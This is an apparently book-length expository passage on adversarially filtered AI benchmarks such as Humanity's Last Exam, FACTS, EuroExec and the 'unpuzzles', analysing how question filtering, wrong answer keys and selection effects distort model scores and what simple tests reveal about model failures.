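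AdvScore combines three quantities for each question:

- The margin is the probability that a typical skilled person answers correctly, minus the same probability for a typical skilled model. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group.
- Disagreement is how much the predicted probabilities vary among the most skilled people.
- Informativeness runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the question's discrimination.

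A question's AdvScore is its margin divided by one plus the disagreement, then multiplied by one plus the informativeness. A dataset's AdvScore is the average of its questions' scores. The score is positive when people have the advantage and negative when models do.

For example, suppose skilled people have a skill of 1, skilled models have a skill of 0, and a question's difficulty is 0.5. With a discrimination of 2, people have a 73% chance of answering correctly and models have a 27% chance, a margin of 0.46. With a discrimination of 0.2, the chances are 52% and 48%, and the margin shrinks to 0.05, which is how the metric handles the question about Georgia.

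The separate penalty for disagreement has a much smaller effect. It can reduce a question's score by at most a third, and the average disagreement in the four datasets that Sung and colleagues compared implies a reduction of at most 10%. The penalty also misses questions with a discrimination near zero, because the model then predicts about 50% for every expert, which looks like perfect agreement. Those questions already have almost no margin, though.

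| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin | Disagreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

TrickMe contains the Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can*. FM2 contains claims to check against evidence, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that need two steps, such as who directed the highest-grossing film. The ten models in the comparison range from a 2020 retrieval system to GPT-4 and Llama 3. When Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores year by year, TrickMe's score was the highest in 2020 but then fell sharply, while the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle were negative from 2022 on. AdvQA's score declined least, but the comparison ends in 2024, so its positive score may not hold for current models.

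Sung and colleagues built AdvQA themselves. Trivia experts wrote 399 questions in 2023 using an interface that showed the answers of several small models. An editor revised and filtered the questions, and expert teams then played against models and flagged faulty ones, which left 182 questions. To answer one of them, solvers must work out that the second letter of BRICS stands for Russia and then name its president. People could answer Vladimir Putin, while GPT-4 answered "Russia".

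Sung and colleagues calculated AdvScore after these questions had been selected, and gave prizes to the writers with the highest scores. The editing and the expert players may therefore explain much of AdvQA's result. A team could use the metric to discard questions that are hard for everyone or easy for models, but would first need enough human answers to estimate each question's difficulty. Sung and colleagues name this reliance on human experts as a main limitation.

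The score also depends on which models and people answer the questions. Adding weak models to the pool lowers the average that defines a "skilled" model, which can raise a dataset's score even if its questions stay the same. The human answers for Bamboogle came from crowdworkers, while those for AdvQA came from both crowdworkers and trivia teams, and this difference may explain part of the gap between the two datasets.

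Item response theory in this form gives each person or model a single skill value. This is convenient for ranking but unsuited to testing whether a system can handle a particular type of reasoning, because a model that is excellent at dates and poor at counting gets one value for both. Sung and colleagues tried to recover such differences by labelling the AdvQA questions and estimating which features went with high scores. Common-sense knowledge ranked near the top, but it is doubtful that their example measures common sense. It asks which play you get by taking four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. To reach *Three Sisters*, a solver must know that the two are among the American women's colleges called the Seven Sisters, subtract four and recognise the result as a play by Chekhov.

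Selecting questions by AdvScore also doesn't restore the skills that adversarial selection leaves out. A question that people and models both answer easily has a margin near zero, so keeping only high-scoring questions removes it. The remaining test may be fairer to people and free of badly worded questions, but it still covers only part of the task.

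## Expert exams filtered against frontier models

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) applies adversarial selection to questions at the level of university research. Its contributors were subject experts who had to write questions that several leading models all failed, whereas ANLI's online workers tried to fool one model at a time. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released the exam in January 2025. By then, leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

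### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

A typical HLE question is narrow and has a short answer that a program can check. One asks how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and about a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how the organisers selected them:

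1. A contributor entered a question and its answer, and several models tried it, including GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google.
2. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question went forward only if the models did worse, on average, than random guessing.
3. Experts reviewed the surviving questions in two rounds and approved the best ones.

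Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. The organisers then offered rewards to people who reported major errors, and the final set has 2,500 questions. The organisers also paid prizes from a $500,000 pool, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. For a question at the edge of a specialist field, this usually means the contributor's answer went unchecked, because few people can rework a research-level derivation that quickly. ANLI's verifiers, by contrast, could read a passage and judge a sentence about it within five minutes.

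### Low scores and high confidence

On the final set, GPT-4o got 2.7% right and o1 got 8.0%. Both models had helped select the questions, but they scored above zero because their answers vary between runs and they can guess at multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1, which played no part in the filter, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, so HLE was hard for that generation of models in general, including those that had not screened it. Phan and colleagues warn that small rises from near zero are weak evidence of progress.

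*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) also asked each model to state its confidence in every answer. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident but only 10% accurate has an error of about 80 points. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that most models still had errors above 70% in mid-2025, and points out that HLE's main score gives no credit for answering "I don't know".

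The filter produces some of this apparent overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. If a test builder keeps only the 100 failures, the same model has 90% confidence and no correct answers, a calibration error of 90 points. The effect is strongest for the models used as filters and weaker for models that share fewer of their failures. HLE's early calibration errors show that models were badly overconfident on its questions, but they don't measure overconfidence on expert questions in general.

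### Why wrong answers pass the filter

In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One HLE question is what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both roles. The official answer was "less than 1", because hardware can introduce tiny numerical differences. In theory, the rate is exactly 1, and *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected the answer. A model that understood the theory would have answered 1, and the filter would have counted that as a failure.

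Questions with wrong official answers therefore pass the filter easily, while sound questions pass only if they are difficult. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If the models never give those wrong answers, all 50 pass. The table shows how the result changes with the number of the 950 sound questions that the models can answer. The last column assumes that reviewers then catch half of the wrong answers and reject no sound questions.

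| Sound questions the models get right | Sound questions left | Wrong answers left | Share wrong after the filter | Share wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34.5% | 20.8% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72.5% | 56.8% |

The contributors are equally careful in all three rows. The share of wrong answers rises only because better models remove more of the sound questions. Catching half of the errors brings the share back to the original 5% with the weakest models, but with the strongest models, most of the answers in the finished test are still wrong.

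HLE's filter passed about 19% of attempts, so it could have multiplied the share of questions with a wrong answer key by at most 5.4. If 3% of attempts had a wrong key, up to 16% of the questions sent to reviewers would have had one. This limit is rough because contributors may have entered several versions of the same question.

### How many HLE answers are wrong?

In 2025, FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, examined HLE's biology and chemistry questions using human review and AI analysis of the published literature. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

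HLE's organisers, Phan and colleagues, report lower figures. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the public set, and with about 18% in a review of biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer per question, the figure was 25%. A lone reviewer of such specialised material will sometimes be wrong, so part of the gap between the audits may come from how many people checked each answer.

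Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. The auditors also ran several leading models eight times on each question and treated consistent disagreement with the official answer as a second sign of a possible error. Alibaba's experts made the final decision. For questions that looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose between them or combined them.

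The audit passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three-quarters of HLE, but they are not all necessarily wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores. Many of the uncertain questions come from engineering, the humanities and other fields where the auditors lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

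Their model scores allow a better estimate. The table covers questions without images. "Edited" means that the auditors changed the question or the answer. The last column is an estimate from the other figures.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, corrected | Unedited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
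| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | about 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the edited questions and 10 on the full set. If nothing else changed, the edited questions make up about 26% of the full set (10/38), and most of the other models' scores give the same figure. This is an upper estimate of the share of questions with wrong answers, among those the auditors could settle, because some edits only repaired notation.

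Once corrected, the edited questions were easier than the unedited ones for all seven models in the published table. The filter would produce this pattern, since a question with a wrong official answer can pass the filter without being difficult. But the auditors also used models' answers as evidence, so their corrections may favour answers that models can reach. Some of the unedited questions are also uncertain, and any wrong official answers among them would lower scores on that group.

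The corrections changed the scores much more than the ranking. The seven models stayed in the same order, except that two previously tied models were now 0.6 points apart. The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. On the edited questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, because many of its confident answers had been correct but marked wrong.

### Filtering with models outside the comparison

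In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid penalising the models they planned to compare. Their FACTS Parametric test, from Google, measures how well models recall facts without searching the web. It starts from questions that reflect what many users want to know, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web for a draft answer to each question, and the researchers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page supported that answer. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then tried to answer from memory, and the researchers kept only the questions that all five missed. Three people checked each remaining question and answer, and another person reviewed any correction. The finished test has 2,104 questions, and the researchers used it to compare a different group of models,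 all paid commercial ones.

This design largely answers Bowman's complaint that the target model scores zero by construction, because none of the compared models was used to filter the questions. Models similar to the five used as filters may still be at a disadvantage, as Phang and colleagues' filtered datasets suggest.

Gemini also influenced which questions were selected. During filtering, an open-weight model counted as wrong if it disagreed with Gemini's draft answer, even if the draft was wrong. Human checkers could correct the answer later, but they could not restore a question dropped because Gemini had found no support for it on Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the answers. Cheng and colleagues did check the grading for bias, and a panel of models from three companies gave the same ranking.

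FACTS Parametric is better protected than HLE against errors in its answer key because its facts are easy to look up, but its coverage is just as incomplete. It uses the least common topics that met its criteria and excludes every question that any of five models answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 76.4% therefore doesn't measure the share of users' factual questions the model can answer.

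FACTS Search, another part of the same leaderboard, has a possible bias that the separate filter avoids, because it ranks a model that was also used to filter its questions. It tests how well models use a search engine, and its builders removed all questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. For some groups of questions, they also removed those that a Gemini model could answer *with* a search engine. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score of the 15 models, 60.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9%, compared with 77.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on the other three parts of the leaderboard. A penalty from the filter could explain this pattern, but so could weaker search skills. Any penalty did not stop the newer Gemini 3 Pro from coming first on FACTS Search, with 83.8%.

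### Experts writing against a difficulty gate

A question with no single correct answer needs a different filter. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business professionals wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own work in Europe. Each task came with a checklist of five to ten things a good response should contain.

Before a task could enter the test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered it five times. Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 then graded them against the checklist. If the answers met more than 60% of the items on average, the author had to rewrite the task, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per task.

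Six stronger models then answered the tasks, and two experts judged each response. A response counted as solving a task if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for qualities such as reasoning and local knowledge. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, solving 56.9% of the tasks. Human answers to 33 of the tasks, which the experts judged without knowing who wrote them, reached 92.4%.

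The gap between these scores overstates how far the model was behind a typical professional. The people who wrote the tasks also wrote the human answers, so they knew what was on the checklists. Another professional might give good advice but miss several of those items. But in 74% of cases, the judges ranked the human answer above every model's, so the checklist alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A fairer comparison would also include answers from experts who had not seen the checklist.

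Rewriting the checklist creates another problem, because an author can get past the gate by asking for points that few people would think to mention rather than by setting a harder task. The gate can therefore let through arbitrary requirements, just as HLE's filter lets through wrong official answers. Human judging keeps an automatic grader's mistakes out of the final scores, but the judges still mark responses against the author's list.

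EuroExec keeps more easy cases than HLE because a task could stay in even if Haiku satisfied half or more of its checklist. But it excludes tasks on which Haiku averaged above 60%, so the scores don't show how often models would fail in an ordinary working week.

The gate may also put Anthropic's other models at a disadvantage. Fable 5 came second on the 100 tasks that were hardest for Haiku, though it still ranked first on the full test. It may share weaknesses with Haiku, but with so few tasks, the drop could also be chance.

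### Keeping questions that some models answer

*ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) used a milder filter. It tests whether models can recognise the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. A program generated 2,200 four-choice questions from property listings and architects' project pages, 200 for each of eleven kinds of task. The researchers kept only the questions that at most two of four models answered correctly. Both researchers then reviewed each remaining question and rejected any that either considered unsolvable.

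| Screening models that were right | Questions before review | Questions in the final test | Share kept | Other models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.7% |
| One | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.4% |
| Two | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.0% |

Questions survived review least often when all four models had missed them. This fits the prediction that faulty questions are more common among those that models miss, but the researchers also balanced the final selection, so they may have dropped some sound questions. Errors in the answer key are less likely here than on HLE because the program has a record of which images belong to the same building. The greater risk is that a question's images don't contain enough information to identify the building.

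The last column gives the accuracy of models not used in the screening. Parikh and García del Castillo y López conclude that the screening identified general difficulty, not weaknesses of particular models. The steady rise is good evidence of general difficulty, but it doesn't rule out some effect from particular models' weaknesses, because many of the other models come from the same companies as the screening models and may share their faults.

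Chance also affected the selection. During screening, the four models gave a total of 565 correct answers on the final 354 questions. Three of them appear on the published leaderboard, and those three alone gave 645 correct answers when tested again. Some questions must have passed the screening because a model happened to fail them once, or because the test conditions differed. The copies of RoBERTa in *Beat the AI* gained for a similar reason.

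The filter kept questions that up to two of the four screening models answered correctly, so being used for screening lowers a model's score less than it would under a stricter filter. GPT-4.1, one of the four, still scored 78.0% and came fourth of 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 83.9%, while people without architectural training scored 35.4%. But the test covers easy cases poorly, because the filter removed 1,187 questions, more than half of the original pool, that three or four of the models could answer.

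### From under 10% to 80%

Scores on HLE have risen quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 46.4% on the original exam as of 1 May 2026, with a calibration error of 51, according to an online encyclopedia's article on *Humanity's Last Exam*. On 22 September 2026, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam among its legacy tests.

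The difference between 46.4% and 80.2% reflects both better models and a different selection of questions. Zhai and colleagues' corrections alone raised scores by 8 to 12 points, so removing faulty questions could account for some of the difference.

Even so, most of the rise since January 2025 must be real progress on questions of this kind. Random variation can't explain it, because the filter models gained only a few points when retested. The public questions could have leaked into training data, and the organisers keep a private set to check for this. The three leading companies on HLE-Diamond are also the three whose earlier models were used in the filter, so their lead is unlikely to come from having been left out of it.

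The size of the rise is harder to interpret, because the organisers created the low starting point by removing questions the models could already answer. At least one filter model answered correctly on about 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or 81%. A new model that could answer all of those and 46% of the rest would get about 90% of all the attempts right. It would score 46% on the exam, while the filter models, which between them got 81% of the attempts right, would each score below 10%.

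This calculation assumes that the new model can still answer everything the older ones could. HLE contains almost none of those questions, so its scores can't confirm this. The organisers could check by giving new models a random sample of the rejected attempts, after verifying the answers. High scores on both that sample and HLE would be much stronger evidence of broad expert knowledge. Simpler questions need their own tests, since *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models still occasionally fail elementary tasks.

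## Simple tests given to frontier models

Expert exams leave out easy questions, so researchers have to test separately whether frontier models still fail them. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, using school arithmetic, pronouns, trivial versions of famous puzzles, and pictures that people can work through in half a minute. Models failed some items on every test, but a failure can mean that the model lacks a skill, that it has the skill but uses it unreliably, or that the item is faulty.

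### School questions with the faulty ones removed

When a model scores 95% on an old benchmark, the other 5% could come from the model's mistakes or from errors in the benchmark. To separate the two, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned 15 older benchmarks, using random samples of many of the larger ones. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong official answers and deleted questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

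One deleted question from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, begins with ten cattle stalls but later mentions "each of the twenty stalls". The researchers deleted 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions in their sample and corrected the answer to one more. They deleted between 16% and 34% of the questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets, mostly because the questions had too many acceptable answers to list.

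Faulty questions and answers accounted for 48% of the models' apparent errors on GSM8K, but only 10% on the Winograd set of pronoun questions. The table gives the number of errors that remained after cleaning, for models available in January 2025.

| Model | GSM8K (274 questions) | High-school mathematics (268) | Winograd (195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
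| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (August) | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 6 | 22 |

All 24 models and settings in the study missed at least one GSM8K question and at least three Winograd questions. In one of the Winograd questions, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it got full of ink". Most models answered that "it" was the pen.

Strong models still made mistakes on school-level problems in early 2025. o1 got 272 of 274 GSM8K questions right, so it could do school arithmetic. But its error rate of 0.7% would matter to a company that needed 10,000 such calculations, because about 73 would be wrong.

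These rates are more informative than a collection of striking failures, because the researchers started from ordinary questions and didn't keep only the ones that models missed. Some faulty questions may remain where every model gave the official answer, but these can't add false errors. The main weakness is that the samples are small. A perfect score on 150 questions, for instance, is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

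### Lacking a skill or using it unreliably

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes outright failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. An average score can hide this difference. Suppose two models attempt every question on a test five times, and each averages 60%. The first always gets the same 60% of the questions right. The second has an independent 60% chance of being right on each attempt at every question.

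| | Average score | Questions right at least once | Questions right all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Second model | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The first model seems to lack something that the other 40% of the questions require. The second can answer nearly all of them, but not reliably.

Repeating the questions is one of several controls that help to tell these cases apart:

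| Control | Result if the model lacks the skill | Result if it uses the skill unreliably |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same item | It fails nearly every time | It sometimes succeeds |
| Reword the item, keeping the logic | It fails all the versions | It succeeds on some versions |
| Vary the length | It fails even the shortest items | It fails more often as items get longer |
| Sample the items at random | It fails most items that need the skill | It fails a smaller share of them |

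No single control is enough to explain why a model fails a simple question. Vendrow and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small usually named the earlier of two events when asked which happened second. On newly generated questions of this form, each failed more than 85% of the time, far more often than it would have by guessing. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked about a Russian blockade of Azov and the Treaty of Constantinople, it correctly worked out that the blockade came first, then gave the blockade as its answer. Its working shows that it could put the events in order and made its mistake afterwards, whereas the repeated failures alone would suggest that it couldn't order them.

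A second pattern was less regular. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 pupils need exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake about 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number.

Greater capability may not remove this kind of variation. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows models through multi-step tasks, reports that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. It also reports that models score better on safety and predictability on a set of tasks with the grading errors removed, so some apparent unreliability comes from errors in the tests.

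### When the tasks get longer

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, studied length directly. They wrote programs that generate four kinds of problem and make each one longer on demand:

- In the counting tasks, the model counts how often certain words, or a single letter, occur in a paragraph.
- In the logic tasks, it decides which of four combinations of true and false makes a formula true, or which of four formulas is the negation of another.
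- The word problems are chains of statements such as "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob."
- In the travel problems, it plans a route that visits a required number of cities within a budget.

The table compares the shortest and longest versions of some of these tasks. Many of the scores come from only 20 problems and have margins of error of up to 23 points.

| Task | o3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
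|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one word in a short paragraph | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Count six words in a longer one | 100% | 95% | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Evaluate a formula with 4 levels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| Evaluate a formula with 12 levels | 45% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 17% |
| Word problem with up to 3 levels of inference | 70% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Word problem with up to 9 levels | 75% | 35% | 55% | 20% | 5% |
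| Visit 5 of 10 cities | 55% | 95% | 90% | 45% | 5% |
| Visit 8 of 20 cities | 75% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Most of these scores fell sharply, but scores can fall sharply even when every step is easy. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 300 steps 5% of the time. Malek and colleagues cite this accumulation of small errors as one cause of the failures.

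Models also changed their approach on long problems. On large formulas, they looked for quick ways to rule out some of the four options instead of working through the whole formula. On travel problems, they tried a few routes and declared the task impossible, or invented details that made a route fit the budget. In these failures, the models abandoned a method they apply successfully to small problems, rather than making a slip while following it.

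A model that correctly evaluates every short logic problem, with formulas four levels deep, understands "and", "or" and "not", even if it fails on twelve-level formulas. Each added level can double the length of a formula, so a twelve-level formula can take up to 256 times as much work as a four-level one.

Malek and colleagues describe the long versions as tedious for people but still easy. Their tables include no human scores to confirm this, and few people would work through a very long formula without a mistake. Travel planning probably also gets harder, not just more tedious, because extra cities can greatly increase the number of possible routes.

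In one contrary result in the tables, DeepSeek-R1 chose the correct negation of a four-level formula only 15% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, but scored 82% on twelve-level formulas with the same kind of variable names. Since it could negate the longer formulas, its low score on the shorter ones can't come from a lack of skill, and a problem with the answer format or the grading is more likely. Without the results on longer formulas, the 15% would have looked like strong evidence that the model couldn't negate formulas.

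GPT-4o always counted a single word correctly in the tests, but it counted a single letter correctly only 15% of the time. Letters are harder to count because language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters. Even so, o1 counted the letters correctly in every test. The later o3 did worse, counting correctly 80% of the time on short paragraphs and 45% on longer ones.

The newest of these models, o3, dates from April 2025. On the word and travel problems, it did about as well at the longest lengths as at the shortest, given the margins of error, so not all of these models got worse as the problems got longer.

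### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

For the second part of the study, the researchers made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles, meant to make the answers obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles".

One of the original problems concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all of them end up the same colour?

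Each meeting leaves the difference between the numbers of any two colours unchanged or changes it by three. For one colour to take over, the other two must both fall to zero, so the difference between them must become zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which can reach zero in steps of three, so the answer is no.

The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after these 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon, so the answer is yes and finding it takes no algebra.

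OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but only after checking that the old proof of impossibility no longer applied. This doesn't prove that the chameleons *can* all become the same colour, and o1 missed the simple pairing that does. In another case it gave the wrong answer for a similar reason. A famous puzzle describes a woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely, since it includes the second. The unpuzzle states that Linda *is* active in the movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 chose bank teller and gave the explanation for the original puzzle.

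To test whether such errors came from recalling the originals, the researchers had models rewrite 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two teams meet, they all switch to the third.

| Model | All 97: original | All 97: unpuzzle | Set of 64: original | Set of 64: unpuzzle | Set of 64: reworded |
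|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |

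On the full set, every model scored lower on the easy versions (the unpuzzles) than on the hard originals, by 13 to 62 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest gap, scoring 79.4% on the originals and 17.5% on the unpuzzles. On the set of 64, all nine models tested scored 5 to 19 points higher on the reworded versions than on the unpuzzles. If the models had simply lacked the skill, rewording a problem, for example by changing chameleons to football fans, should have made no difference.

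Scores can be compared within each evaluation but not between the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about six of the 97 originals in the first evaluation but about 18 of a 64-problem subset of them in the second, so the runs or the grading must have differed. Within that subset, o3 did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the originals, so the claim that every model does worse on the easy versions doesn't hold there.

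The wrong answers are further evidence of recall. People graded the solutions to the full set, and o1 got about 39 of the unpuzzles wrong. In 32 of those cases its solution contained material from the original puzzle, and in 22 it was almost exactly the original solution. As with the word-overlap rule and HANS, the model usually makes the specific mistake that the explanation predicts.

### How the unpuzzles were chosen

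The instructions for unpuzzles told writers to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's solution or answer, and to try again if they didn't. So the unpuzzles were also collected adversarially. In one example from the instructions, one person opens every locker in a row of 100, then another closes every second one, which leaves 50 open. The writers noted that Gemini answered 10, which is the answer to the original puzzle, where 100 people walk past.

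Like other adversarial scores, these don't estimate how often models fail on simplified puzzles in general. Adversarial writing probably lowers scores most for the models that the writers used and their close relatives. Gemini 1.5 Pro's very low score would fit this, but the instructions don't name a version.

The researchers kept an unpuzzle only if a model failed to solve it, but they kept a reworded puzzle only if the model that had rewritten it could also solve it. These two filters would produce some of the improvement even if no model had memorised anything. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given the errors copied from the originals, but how much it explains is uncertain. A fairer comparison would fix both versions before showing either to a model.

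This kind of selection is common. Song and colleagues observe that research on reasoning failures typically starts with simple tests that reveal glaring errors and then moves to larger evaluations. To measure how often a model fails, the larger evaluation must also sample cases that nobody chose for being surprising.

Other tests contain mistakes. Malek and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning models' performance collapsed once puzzles passed a certain level of complexity. Critics found that some of the puzzles had no solution, and said the study may have overlooked limits on how much text a model could write.

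### Counting, tracing and comparing in pictures

The gap between people and models in these studies is widest on visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on ActiveVision, a set of 85 questions about pictures. The questions cover 17 kinds of task in three groups: counting scattered things such as loops of rope, following a path such as a line of footprints, and comparing shapes in different parts of an image.

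For each question, a program drew a diagram with a known answer, and an image generator turned it into something like a photograph. Three people answered all 85 questions and averaged 96.1%. The best of them missed only two, which means that few questions could have had a wrong official answer or an unreadable picture.

| Model, at its highest effort | Correct out of 85 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 10.6% |
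| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 4.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2.4% |

The models couldn't run code or use other tools. More reasoning helped little. Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, while its cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold. At the lowest effort, it did no better with the picture than without it.

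On three tasks, the models had to list, in order, what a path passed. They usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none completed a path correctly in any of 18 runs across different models and effort settings. If they were making only occasional slips, they would have got further along some paths and finished a few of the short ones. Length therefore doesn't explain these failures, though it might explain those on Malek and colleagues' tasks.

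When asked about differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 almost always answered "none" at medium effort and above, so it missed every real difference and never reported a false one. On counting questions, models left out a larger share of the objects in more crowded pictures. The counting results look somewhat worse because an answer that is off by one earns no credit.

These results come closer than the others to showing a missing skill, because the models fail at the first step and at every level of effort, and people confirm that the questions can be answered. The models struggle to extract the steps from a picture, but they may still be able to follow steps described in words.

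The choice of tasks also affects the overall score. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models take in a picture once and then work from something like a description of it, so they designed tasks that no short description would be enough to solve. They don't mention removing questions that a model had answered, and the program sampled five questions for each task. ActiveVision therefore depends less on any one model's errors than the unpuzzles do. But all 17 tasks target a suspected weakness, so a score of 3.5% doesn't show how often Claude Fable 5 misreads an ordinary photograph.

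The results changed considerably when the models worked as coding agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs. Claude Fable 5 got 50.6% right, GPT-5.5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. The agents did best at comparing shapes, which a program can measure, and none solved any of the questions about tangled loops. They took 12 to 15 minutes per question, while people took about 34 seconds.

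The agents' programs often mistook shadows or textures for part of the pattern. In one maze, the program treated a shadowed hedge as an open corridor, and the agent accepted the route even though the mistake was visible in the picture it had just made. The agents knew a workable method but couldn't tell when it had gone wrong. All these scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and scores on other simple tests have changed a lot within a few months.

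### Failures that have gone

SimpleBench is a test of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some with misleading wording. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reports that the questions were meant to be easy for people but hard for the models of the time. The low early scores were therefore partly due to this design.

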